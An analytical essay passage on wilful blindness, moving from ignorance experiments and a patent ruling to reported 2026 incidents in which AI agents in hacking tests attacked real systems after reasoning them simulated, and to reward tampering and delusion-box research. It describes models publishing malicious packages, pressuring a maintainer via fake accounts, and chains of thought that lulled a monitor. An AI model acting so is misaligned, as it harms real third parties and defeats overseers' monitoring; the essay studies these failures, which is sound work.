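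A chooser who does not click has no reason to prefer B for the stranger's sake, because either option pays the stranger $3 on average. If she clicks and then chooses whichever option gives the stranger $5, the stranger's average rises from $3 to $5 and hers falls from $6 to $5.50. Anyone willing to give up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 more should want to do this. The information would not have changed what the 26% who chose A in the basic version did, so they can account for some of the refusals, but not all of them if 44% refused. Some people apparently would give up money to avoid harming a stranger if they knew about the harm, but would rather not know.

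People might also leave the payments hidden because clicking takes some effort and delays the payment, or because they tend to leave things as they are. Larson and Capra (2009) removed these differences by asking choosers to open one of two folders, one marked as revealing the stranger's payments and the other as not revealing them. They also arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% of the choosers preferred not to know, and all of them took the $6. When interests conflicted, 78% chose B with full information, compared with 22% when they could avoid the information. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only 54 students, half of them recipients.

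Larger collections of studies give similar figures. Grossman and Hua count 14 studies in which 1,492 of 3,332 people stayed ignorant, or 45%, with a range from 16% to 73%. *Ignorance by choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. It found that 40% avoided easily available information, and that the chance to avoid it reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

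Some of these people were not looking for an excuse. In a 2014 study by Grossman, the proportion who stayed ignorant fell sharply when participants had to make an explicit choice, and fell again when they would see the information unless they declined it. Inattention probably accounts for part of the effect, and a few studies found no effect at all. But participants who would stay ignorant by default readily looked when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish, which is hard to explain by laziness.

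In these experiments, one click revealed the whole truth, so people could not stop halfway. Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, instead gave people information in stages about whether a selfish choice would hurt somebody else. People with a selfish motive were more likely to keep seeking information after news that the choice was harmful and to stop after news that it was harmless, much like the owner with his surveyor.

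Chen and Heese found no evidence that the selfish motive left other people worse off. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that people who hope for good news may gather more information overall and so decide better. Likewise, in the example of the 1,000 ships, the owner who stops at 5% sends out 47 unsound ships, which is more than with a full inspection but fewer than with none. Whether selective stopping does damage therefore depends on what the person would otherwise have done.

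Avoiding information leaves a person's estimate unchanged, but Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2015), in *Conveniently Upset*, found a case in which the belief itself seems to change. They modified the game so that the recipient could accept a side payment in exchange for shrinking the total amount of money. They then gave some choosers the power to take more of the recipient's tokens, without announcing it. These choosers took more, and they were also more likely to believe that the recipient had accepted the side payment, even when they could win a prize for accuracy. The choosers' extra power was no evidence about the recipient's honesty, but taking tokens from a corrupt recipient would seem less unfair.

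People can therefore abuse a belief-based rule in two ways. Di Tella's choosers would pass it with estimates that are too low, which a comparison with the evidence could expose. An owner who stops his surveyor early would pass it with an accurate estimate, so we could detect the fault only by checking which questions he asked and when he stopped asking.

### Wilful blindness in law

Courts have long dealt with defendants who deliberately avoided learning the facts. American lawyers call this *wilful blindness*, and the US Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

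The French company SEB had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply a fryer for the American market. It bought one of SEB's in Hong Kong, where the product carried no American patent marking, and copied everything but its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter. Pentalpha sold the fryers to an American company, which resold them, and SEB sued.

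That letter is a good example of a test designed to reassure. Suppose Pentalpha was 80% confident that the fryer had a patent, and that a lawyer who did not know about the copying would find such a patent only one time in five. After a clean search its credence should have been

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2} \approx 0.76$$

so the letter gave it almost no reason to change its mind. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the Court's opinion, could think of no motive for withholding the information except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability.

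The law on inducing others to infringe a patent required Pentalpha to have *known* that the sales were infringing. The Court agreed with this, but held that wilful blindness was enough to establish knowledge, and it decided against Pentalpha by eight votes to one, as *Seeking Clarity With 'Willful Blindness'* reports. Alito set two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
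2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Alito thought this test too weak, because a known risk can be small and indifference requires no effort to avoid the truth. He distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness, which means knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which means being unaware of a risk one should have known about.

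The Court thus treated deliberate avoidance as equal to knowledge for the purpose of liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court had never held this before, and that the ruling could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Alito wrote that such a defendant "can almost be said to have actually known the critical facts", which stops short of claiming that the two states of mind are the same. He said the traditional reason for the doctrine is that people who blind themselves are just as culpable as people who know.

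Justice Anthony Kennedy, the only dissenter, answered that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a law by analogy. He also doubted that willful blindness is as blameworthy as knowledge. A lawyer who avoids finding out that his client is lying on the witness stand may be less culpable than one who knowingly arranges the lie. Kennedy seems right that avoiding a fact is different from knowing it. Pentalpha might still have been liable under his view, because he thought a jury might infer actual knowledge from the same facts.

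Kennedy also argued that a person can think there is a high probability that his acts might infringe a patent and still conclude that they don't. The Court gave no number for "high probability". A coherent person could do both if a 30% chance counts as high, but not if "high" means above one half, because then his credence that the acts don't infringe would be too low for belief.

The Model Penal Code, an influential draft of criminal law, counts someone as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability of it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". That exception would protect a shipowner who has sincerely persuaded himself that his ship is sound. Alito mentions the exception but leaves it out of his own two requirements. A self-deceived owner might still not meet those requirements or the English insurance tests, unless the court looks at what he believed when he avoided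 the surveyor.

Neither agent in the worked examples is wilfully blind by Alito's test, because neither believes that harm is highly probable. The agent that refuses a free test has a credence in harm of 4%, and the owner who stops his surveyor early starts at 10%. Recklessness is a more fitting charge. A 4% chance of killing someone can be a substantial risk, and it is hard to justify taking it when a free test would have removed it.

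## AI agents that judged their real targets to be simulated

In 2026, AI agents (language models that can run commands and use the results to choose their next step) attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Several of them wrote during the attacks that the targets were part of the exercise. Breaking into a company's computers hurts people unless the company is made up, so the agents were in much the same position as a shipowner who may sail if he believes the voyage is harmless. Unlike owners who keep the surveyor away, these agents had plenty of evidence in front of them.

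### The incidents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests its Claude models with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In six of the runs, Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

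In one run, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install software. It wrote early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued that the internet it had reached was simulated, because it did not recognise the authorities that issued the security certificates and the clocks showed 2026. The certificates were genuine, and the year was 2026. Mythos 5 spent most of the run trying to open an account with the registry, and even looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems eventually ran the package. Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

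Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It recognised in all four runs that the system it had found was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, lost access to its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It ran experiments to test whether the internet was real, concluded that it was in a sealed replica of it, and broke into neighbouring systems that it took to be other competitors' targets. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

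In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. It had given the models false information, and they had believed it, "arguably reasonably". That is a sensible starting point because the models were in the same position as the politician whose campaign manager gave him a false report. But he would lose his excuse if he kept relying on the report after much of what he learned contradicted it.

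In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew its first judgment. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now identified the faults as *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to end the task, but a faulty command prevented this, and it then attacked an outside machine.

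Both assessments can be right. Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. But the open connection explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why so much evidence that the systems were real made so little difference.

### Four things that might count as a model's belief

We can find out what a shipowner believes by comparing his assurances with his bets. We can look for evidence of a language model's beliefs in four places, but that evidence was not always consistent.

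The most accessible is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic showed the results of Mythos 5's commands, one at a time, to separate copies of the model and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original chain of thought, Anthropic found only three places, or 1% of actions, where the model clearly took a result as a sign of the real internet. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in the other 27%. (The run had almost 1,900 numbered actions, so the 1% presumably refers to a smaller set.)

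This comparison slightly exaggerates the bias. The researchers asked the copies a question that the original model was free to ignore, although even where it took a side, it chose "real" only about once in 73 cases. The copies also saw the results without the rest of the run, including the earlier assurance that there was no internet access. Suppose that a result is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. A copy that starts undecided should then have a credence of 0.80 that the system is real. A model that trusts its instructions and starts at 0.01 should move only to

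$$\frac{4 \times 0.01}{4 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.04$$

so it could correctly go on calling the system simulated. But after four such results, if they were independent, its credence should be about 0.72, and Mythos 5 saw far more than four. It could answer that the results were not independent, because one very thorough simulation would explain them all. It would then have to consider how likely it was that somebody had copied so much of the internet for a test, and it never systematically investigated this.

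A model's answers to direct questions are another possible measure of what it believes. Researchers pause a copy of the run, insert a question and read the reply. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. About 180 actions later the figure was 15%, and it was close to zero when the package went online. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often, in 27% of answers rather than 13%, when the researchers described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read.

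In one exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that the target was a real third party's system, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it replied that the 5 had been "a lazy hedge" and that the real figure was 1 to 2% or less. The researchers' second question contained no evidence that the target was simulated and, if anything, gave the model some reason to suspect that it was real. The model lowered its estimate when the higher one might have required it to stop, as someone following a belief-based rule has a motive to do. Even the new figure could exceed the 1% limit worked out earlier for a ship full of passengers. When the researchers pressed Mythos 5 in this way after it had admitted some chance of harm, it retreated to certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

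A model's actions are harder to interpret, because they depend on what it wants as well as what it believes. An agent that didn't care about strangers would attack them whether or not it thought they were real. But if we change the evidence and the agent's actions change too, its planning probably uses that evidence. Such changes are the best guide to what the agent predicts.

Finally, Anthropic examined the model's internal representations, using a tool that turns patterns of activity inside the network into short descriptions in ordinary language. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool's descriptions indicated that something was real. A second tool found traces of words such as "perhaps" slightly more often where the model called its environment simulated than elsewhere (11.6% of positions against 8.2%). Anthropic regards this as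 weak evidence, partly because the first tool can invent things. Registering something is also different from believing it, as with the cyclist who responds to the angle of her bicycle. A network processing a genuine payment page may well represent it as a real payment page, even if the model goes on to conclude that its environment is simulated.

### Replaying the runs with different evidence

To find out what the models' actions depended on, Anthropic restarted the runs from chosen points after editing what the model had just seen. At one point, Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. Without edits, it wrote in about 11% of replays that the target might be real. When the researchers added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate information, this rose to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, the same as without the edits.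 In one replay it wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

The researchers then added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet. In these replays, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it. It therefore behaved as though it could continue until it was certain that the target was real. This amounts to a belief-based rule with a threshold for stopping so high that a 50% chance of attacking real people would be acceptable.

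Reminders about the rules worked well at first but became less effective within a few turns. When the latest message told Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that the task did not name, it stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it contributed to the biased reasoning. Such an effect would not require a wish, since a model might continue an attack, and keep describing it in the same terms, mainly because its recent text is full of both.

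The research model's written conclusions had more influence on what it did. It stopped in every replay when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and in none when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. When they inserted nothing and restarted it from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

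This model's bias was also milder. It took 31% of the results it examined as signs of the real internet, while a separate copy judged 66% of them that way. Some of the evidence did point to a simulation, including a missing public file store and implausibly fast replies. Whenever the researchers asked whether it had been biased, it at least partly admitted that it had. When they told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

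Opus 4.7 did not need to think its target was simulated in order to attack it. When the researchers asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. On average, it gave a 47% probability that the target was a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it was a real company with no connection to the exercise. These probabilities are coherent and consistent with thinking that it was probably authorised, but they also imply a one in four chance that it was attacking an unrelated business.

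Editing the evidence confirmed that Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on authorisation. The model went on to access the real site in about 69% of replays, and adding a registration record for an established business left this at 67%. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, mostly cases where the model only read data, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. But the model had hardly considered authorisation on its own, and asked who owned the site or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of its replayed reasoning. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that nobody had.

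### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar behaviour in its tests between 25 and 28 July. In 122 runs on two hacking challenges, it identified 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), these 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so a faulty connection cannot explain these actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August AISI was not yet sure when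 the agent had realised it was acting in the real world.

The institute's researchers returned to this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October. A model can process only so much text at once, so the software that runs a long-running agent periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took one of these summaries from the point when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

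They then either let the model continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether attacking would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person. When the model continued, another program invented realistic results for its commands so that nothing reached the internet.

With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

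Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models in their main comparison. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. Only Mythos 5 and two other Claude models still showed a clear gap when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic separately replayed the incident, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

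A direct question may produce better answers because it draws attention to the danger. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A model that resumes a task from a summary of its work may never connect the information about the maintainer in that summary with its next action. The shipowner who believes one thing in his office and another at the quay similarly fails to connect the two beliefs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to answering questions.

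But inattention does not explain every case, because the model sometimes raised the danger itself and dismissed it. In one run, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in a public discussion it was planning to interfere with and told itself to be careful, but then wrote that the situation was "presumably staged".

### Mistakes that all favoured the same conclusion

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, every model they tested gave some bad reasons for thinking he was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification that they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. All 15 were arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid argument that he was real.

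Mythos 5's most common mistake was to take a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, found in the maintainer's project, as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI agent planted for the exercise. But human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. If the file is about as likely whether the maintainer is a human or a planted agent, it should not change the model's credence. Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that it had found no other way in, so the attack must be the intended solution and the maintainer must belong to the exercise. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which the model was trying to establish.

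Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in a form of motivated reasoning that favoured whatever would let it complete the task acceptably. They think a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, because Mythos 5 made these mistakes more often than less capable Claude models.

The one-sidedness of the invalid arguments does not by itself show that the models were biased. Because the maintainer was a real person, a model could argue for that conclusion from good evidence, but had to rely on bad arguments to conclude that he was simulated. Even a careless but unbiased reasoner would therefore make more of its invalid arguments for the false conclusion. Knowing that it was in an exercise could also lead a model to expect simulated people, whether or not that belief suited its goals.

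A better test would keep the evidence the same and change what the conclusion permits. The researchers could tell some copies of a model that they may contact only real maintainers and others that they may contact only simulated ones. If each group tended to err towards the conclusion that allowed contact, a motive would be by far the best explanation. If both groups still tended to mistake real maintainers for simulated ones, the cause would more likely be expectation or habit. The closest result so far comes from replays in which the research model gave up its task when it had a way to do so, but Anthropic does not report whether it read the evidence more fairly in them.

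### Objections to the evidence

The follow-up experiments took place in simulations, so a model that said it was in one was right. This is a particular problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, and no other model in more than 8%. Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so the researchers excluded it from their main analysis of the original incident. Its attacks were still outside the scope of its instructions.

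Newer Claude models did much better in these scenarios, though they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore cannot say whether the newer models reason more honestly about their targets or are better at recognising a test.

Both organisations also relied heavily on AI models to classify what other models had written. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, since a faulty classifier should affect both sides of a comparison. In Anthropic's own simulated challenge, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The differences between the models are therefore more informative than the 82% figure alone. The program that ran the challenge was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably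 raised all three figures.

Anthropic was investigating its own products, and it changed its mind about them within six weeks. It has agreed to give METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access to transcripts and staff for a separate review. The University of Surrey's commentary *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained* also calls for independent scrutiny of training practice. AISI's researchers had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the models and describe their evidence about causes as relatively indirect.

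The real incidents are also few. Anthropic found seven runs by four models, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In every case, someone had asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, with the safeguards used on the public versions switched off. Anthropic says the classifiers on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying the behaviour is still important to study because the underlying failures "are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these".

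One of Anthropic's results supports that concern. The company showed the Mythos 5 run to a monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left just the instructions, commands and results, the figure rose to about 50%. The model's reasons for thinking that nobody would be hurt had led the monitor to treat the actions as harmless too.

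### Four readings of what the models believed

There are at least four ways to understand a model that writes "this is simulated" while attacking a real system. It may be making an honest mistake. It may really believe what it writes, but only because its reasoning is biased. It may be avowing something it does not believe, as Audi thinks self-deceivers do. Or it may know that the target is real and not care. Each reading predicts something different in the experiments:

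| Reading | Evidence suggests that the target is real | Someone states outright that it is real | Someone asks about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The model becomes less sure and more cautious | It stops | It gives the same view as in its reasoning |
| Biased belief | It explains the evidence away and continues | It stops, unless it can explain this away too | It gives the same view and defends it badly |
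| Avowal without belief | It may change its wording, but its plans already allow for a real target | It has no new information to act on | Its answer depends on who will read it |
| Knowledge without concern | It admits that the target is real and continues | It continues | It admits the harm |

The models in Anthropic's incidents could plausibly have been honestly mistaken at first, because Anthropic had told them they had no internet access and hacking exercises often include realistic details. An honest mistake does not fit Mythos 5's later behavior, because an honestly mistaken agent should become more careful as its doubts grow. Mythos 5 came to say in 88% of replays that its target might be real, but it was no more careful than before.

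Biased belief fits the research model's behaviour best. What the model wrote about its surroundings determined whether it attacked, and it read the evidence too favourably. If a drive to finish the task counts as a motive, the model comes close to meeting Mele's conditions for self-deception, which don't require an agent to secretly know the truth. This evidence is weaker because the researchers put the decisive sentences into the model's reasoning themselves. The experiment shows that such sentences guide the model's actions, but a sentence the model had reached on its own might have had less effect.

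Mythos 5's behaviour also provides some evidence that it believed it was in a simulation. While searching for a phone number, it reached a payment page and entered a card number that programmers use for testing. It also wondered whether a payment service would have a button for simulating a payment. An agent planning for the real internet would not expect either to work. But these attempts took little effort, and a model that thought a simulation was merely possible might have made them too.

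Mythos 5's answers support the avowal reading, because they became more candid when it thought the operators would not read them and less candid when its permission to continue was at stake. The signs of doubt in its internal representations also support this reading, though weakly. But there is no evidence that a hidden prediction of harm guided anything the model did, in the way that a shipowner who secretly expects a wreck would keep his son ashore. Anthropic found no attempt by Mythos 5 to hide what it had done. Its behaviour also changed suddenly when it learned from a single line that the machine was live, which is hard to explain if it had already been planning on that assumption.

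Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, but it stopped when it learned that it had no permission, so it did care about authorisation, even if it never checked whether it had any. Anthropic's simulated challenge is evidence against the view that Mythos 5 knew its targets were real and didn't care. In every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it wrote that the whole environment was fake (76%) or that just the people in it were (24%), which an agent that didn't care about its victims would have no need to think.

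The strongest evidence for indifference is AISI's finding that 16 statements about a real person and a real internet did not stop Mythos 5 once in 25 runs, while adding an explicit prohibition stopped it in 22. Mythos 5 seems to have responded much more to the prohibition than to the prospect of hurting someone. Anthropic's experiment suggests otherwise, because the line that stopped Mythos 5 there said only that the machine was live and did not prohibit anything. The difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest result, whereas AISI put its statements in a long summary, and even a direct reminder to Mythos 5 about its scope stopped working after a few more turns.

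Different readings fit Mythos 5 at different stages of Anthropic's incident. Early on, it acknowledged a risk to real systems and went ahead, which is recklessness. Later it mostly denied the risk, for reasons that its own copies would have rejected. When it gave a number, it put the chance that the target was real at 5 or 10%, so it did not predict harm in the sense of thinking harm more likely than not.

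AISI's replays come closer to showing an agent that believes an act is harmless while predicting that it will cause harm. Starting from the same summary, Mythos 5 answered that attacking would harm a real person, but also carried on with the attack, sometimes writing that the maintainer was simulated. The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations, so no single run necessarily contained both. We can still treat them as what one agent was disposed to say and do at one moment, in which case Mythos 5 had two conflicting attitudes and acted on the convenient one. However, when Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 statements, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated the longer it worked on the attack.

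## How goals come to shape the beliefs of AI systems

An AI system can arrive at a convenient estimate of harm without wanting to feel innocent. It only needs a step in its planning or training where the value of an outcome affects how likely the system considers that outcome. The clearest example is a planning method that researchers have understood for years and know how to correct.

### Planning as though success were certain

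A planning algorithm usually has a model of the world, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action, and a measure of how good each outcome would be. For each action, it averages the values of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and it picks the action with the best average. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews a different approach, called *control as inference*, in which the algorithm assumes that things will go well and calculates which actions are likely given that assumption. This turns planning into a problem of probability, for which good methods already exist.

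To set the problem up, designers add a variable that records whether an outcome counts as a success, and let the probability of success be the exponential of the outcome's value. (Values are zero or negative, so this never exceeds 1.) Suppose an algorithm has to decide whether a ship should sail. Its model of the world gives harm a probability of 50%. Harm has a value of −2 and no harm a value of 0, so a harmful voyage counts as a success with probability e⁻², or about 0.135, and a harmless one with probability 1. Given success, the probability of harm is

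$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.135}{0.5 \times 0.135 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.12$$

Both figures are calculated correctly. The probability of harm is 50% if the ship sails, and 12% if it sails and the voyage counts as a success. The algorithm's mistake is to use the 12% to decide whether to sail, when the voyage's success is still uncertain.

If the model's probability of harm is 60%, the weighted probability is about 17%. The algorithm then contains one estimate that the voyage will probably do harm and another that it probably won't, and it acts on the lower one. The argument that a coherent agent cannot hold both depends on the assumption that the agent's beliefs and plans draw on a single set of credences, but this algorithm uses two. It needs no censor to keep the two estimates apart, and a programmer could print them side by side.

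The effect on decisions can be large. With harm at 50%, the ordinary average value of sailing is −1, but the weighted method gives

$$\ln\left(0.5 \times e^{-2} + 0.5 \times e^{0}\right) \approx -0.57$$

If a refit costs 0.8 and makes the ship perfectly safe, the ordinary average favours the refit and the weighted method favours sailing. If the value of a wreck is lowered to −10, the ordinary average for sailing drops to −5, but the weighted value drops only to −0.69. It can never go lower, so the weighted method favours sailing however bad a wreck would be. The probability of harm that the algorithm plans with also falls as the wreck gets worse, in this case from 12% to about 0.005%.

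Levine explains this optimism as an assumption that the agent can influence chance events as well as its own actions, with a penalty that grows as it departs from its model. In the example, moving the probability of harm from 50% to 12% raises the average value from −1 to −0.24. Subtracting the penalty of 0.33 gives −0.57, the best available compromise, much as the people in *Optimal Expectations* weigh the comfort of a belief against its drawbacks. But the algorithm can't influence the state of the hull, so accepting the penalty doesn't make harm any less likely.

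The correction is to let the algorithm adjust its choice of actions but not the probabilities its world model gives to outcomes. It then plans with the 50% probability again, values sailing at −1 and prefers the refit. Levine admits that this departure from pure inference is a little unsatisfying, but shows that it is also a standard method of approximation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

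Designers still have to apply the correction. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses Levine's fixed model, and notes that a different simplification, which lets the outcome probabilities vary too, shifts them towards high-value outcomes. The fault is easy to miss when testing on a game without chance, because each action has only one possible outcome. The uncorrected algorithm then has no probabilities to distort and works well.

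### Faking the evidence

An agent can also change the evidence it reasons from without changing how it reasons. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations. They ask what four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would do with it, and argue for their answers informally, giving proofs only where they could.

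An agent that wants a reward signal programs the box to show the maximum reward forever. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If it could otherwise expect half the maximum reward, it will use the box once it is two thirds confident that there is one, if not sooner. An agent with a goal defined by its observations, such as receiving a message that the ship has arrived, programs the box to show that message. An agent that wants to predict its observations correctly uses the box to make them monotonous. Only an agent that wants knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn anything about the world from a program it wrote itself.

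These agents need not end up with false beliefs, although the word "delusion" suggests that they do. The agent that programmed the box knows where the message came from. It resembles a shipowner who forges a clean survey to show the harbour master and still expects a wreck. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, but add that it can still reason and receive information, since it has to replace only the reward. The agents that want to reach a goal or predict correctly do have to block out their observations of the world, but losing that evidence is different from coming to believe that all is well.

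An agent may have a reason to falsify its observations if they affect its reward directly, and not only through its actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to analyse this, with arrows running from causes to effects and from information to the decisions that use it. If every path from an observation to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only possible reason to interfere with the observation is to make it more informative.

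Their example is a small grid in which an agent earns reward by pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. A program sets the reward by counting the diamonds in the agent's camera image. The agent can visit a square that sticks a picture of a diamond on the lens, and it gets the most reward by covering the whole lens with pictures and walking to the goal. If the agent also needs the camera to see where it is going, it has some reason to keep the lens clear. It no longer has that reason if the reward program uses a separate camera.

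One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. The agent remembers sticking the pictures on and knows that it can remove them, so its beliefs can still represent where the real diamonds are. The remedy fails if the reward program interprets those beliefs incorrectly, because the agent could then look for beliefs that the program wrongly counts as success.

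Everitt and colleagues show that one version of this remedy gives an agent no reason to change its beliefs instead of its conduct. The remedy sounds close to a belief-based rule, which might give the agent such a reason by rewarding it for believing that it has done no harm. But in this version, the agent uses its current model of the world to judge every future, including those in which it has altered that model. The current model predicts that adopting a more comforting one would leave the diamonds where they are. A shipowner reasons in the same way if he uses his current credence to assess the value of a lower one. If the reward depended on credence falling below a limit, though, the agent could still gain by ending its inquiries early.

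A model that is wrong from the start would also defeat the remedy. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* answers that inaccurate models cause much simpler disasters anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. This reply fairly defends the design against the delusion box, but it is less reassuring about errors that favour the agent's task, because they may help the agent earn its reward and so go uncorrected.

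Tampering produces a convenient belief more easily when one part of a system plans and another part judges. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine an AI that runs a city and learns what the residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself and soon uses it to approve its own actions. A single coherent agent that did both the planning and the learning would gain nothing directly from this, because it would know who had filled in the forms and could not plan to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction. But a separate component that assumes residents filled in every form can be fooled, and the planner can foresee how. This is close to the divided mind that Pears proposed.

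Everitt and Hutter describe a test for such manipulation. Suppose the judging component currently puts the probability of harm at 40%, and the planner predicts that a plan will lower this estimate to 10% on average. Evidence that hasn't been manipulated should leave the average at 40%, so the gap is evidence of manipulation. The test can give false alarms, because a planner that has more information than the judging component may correctly predict that the estimate will change.

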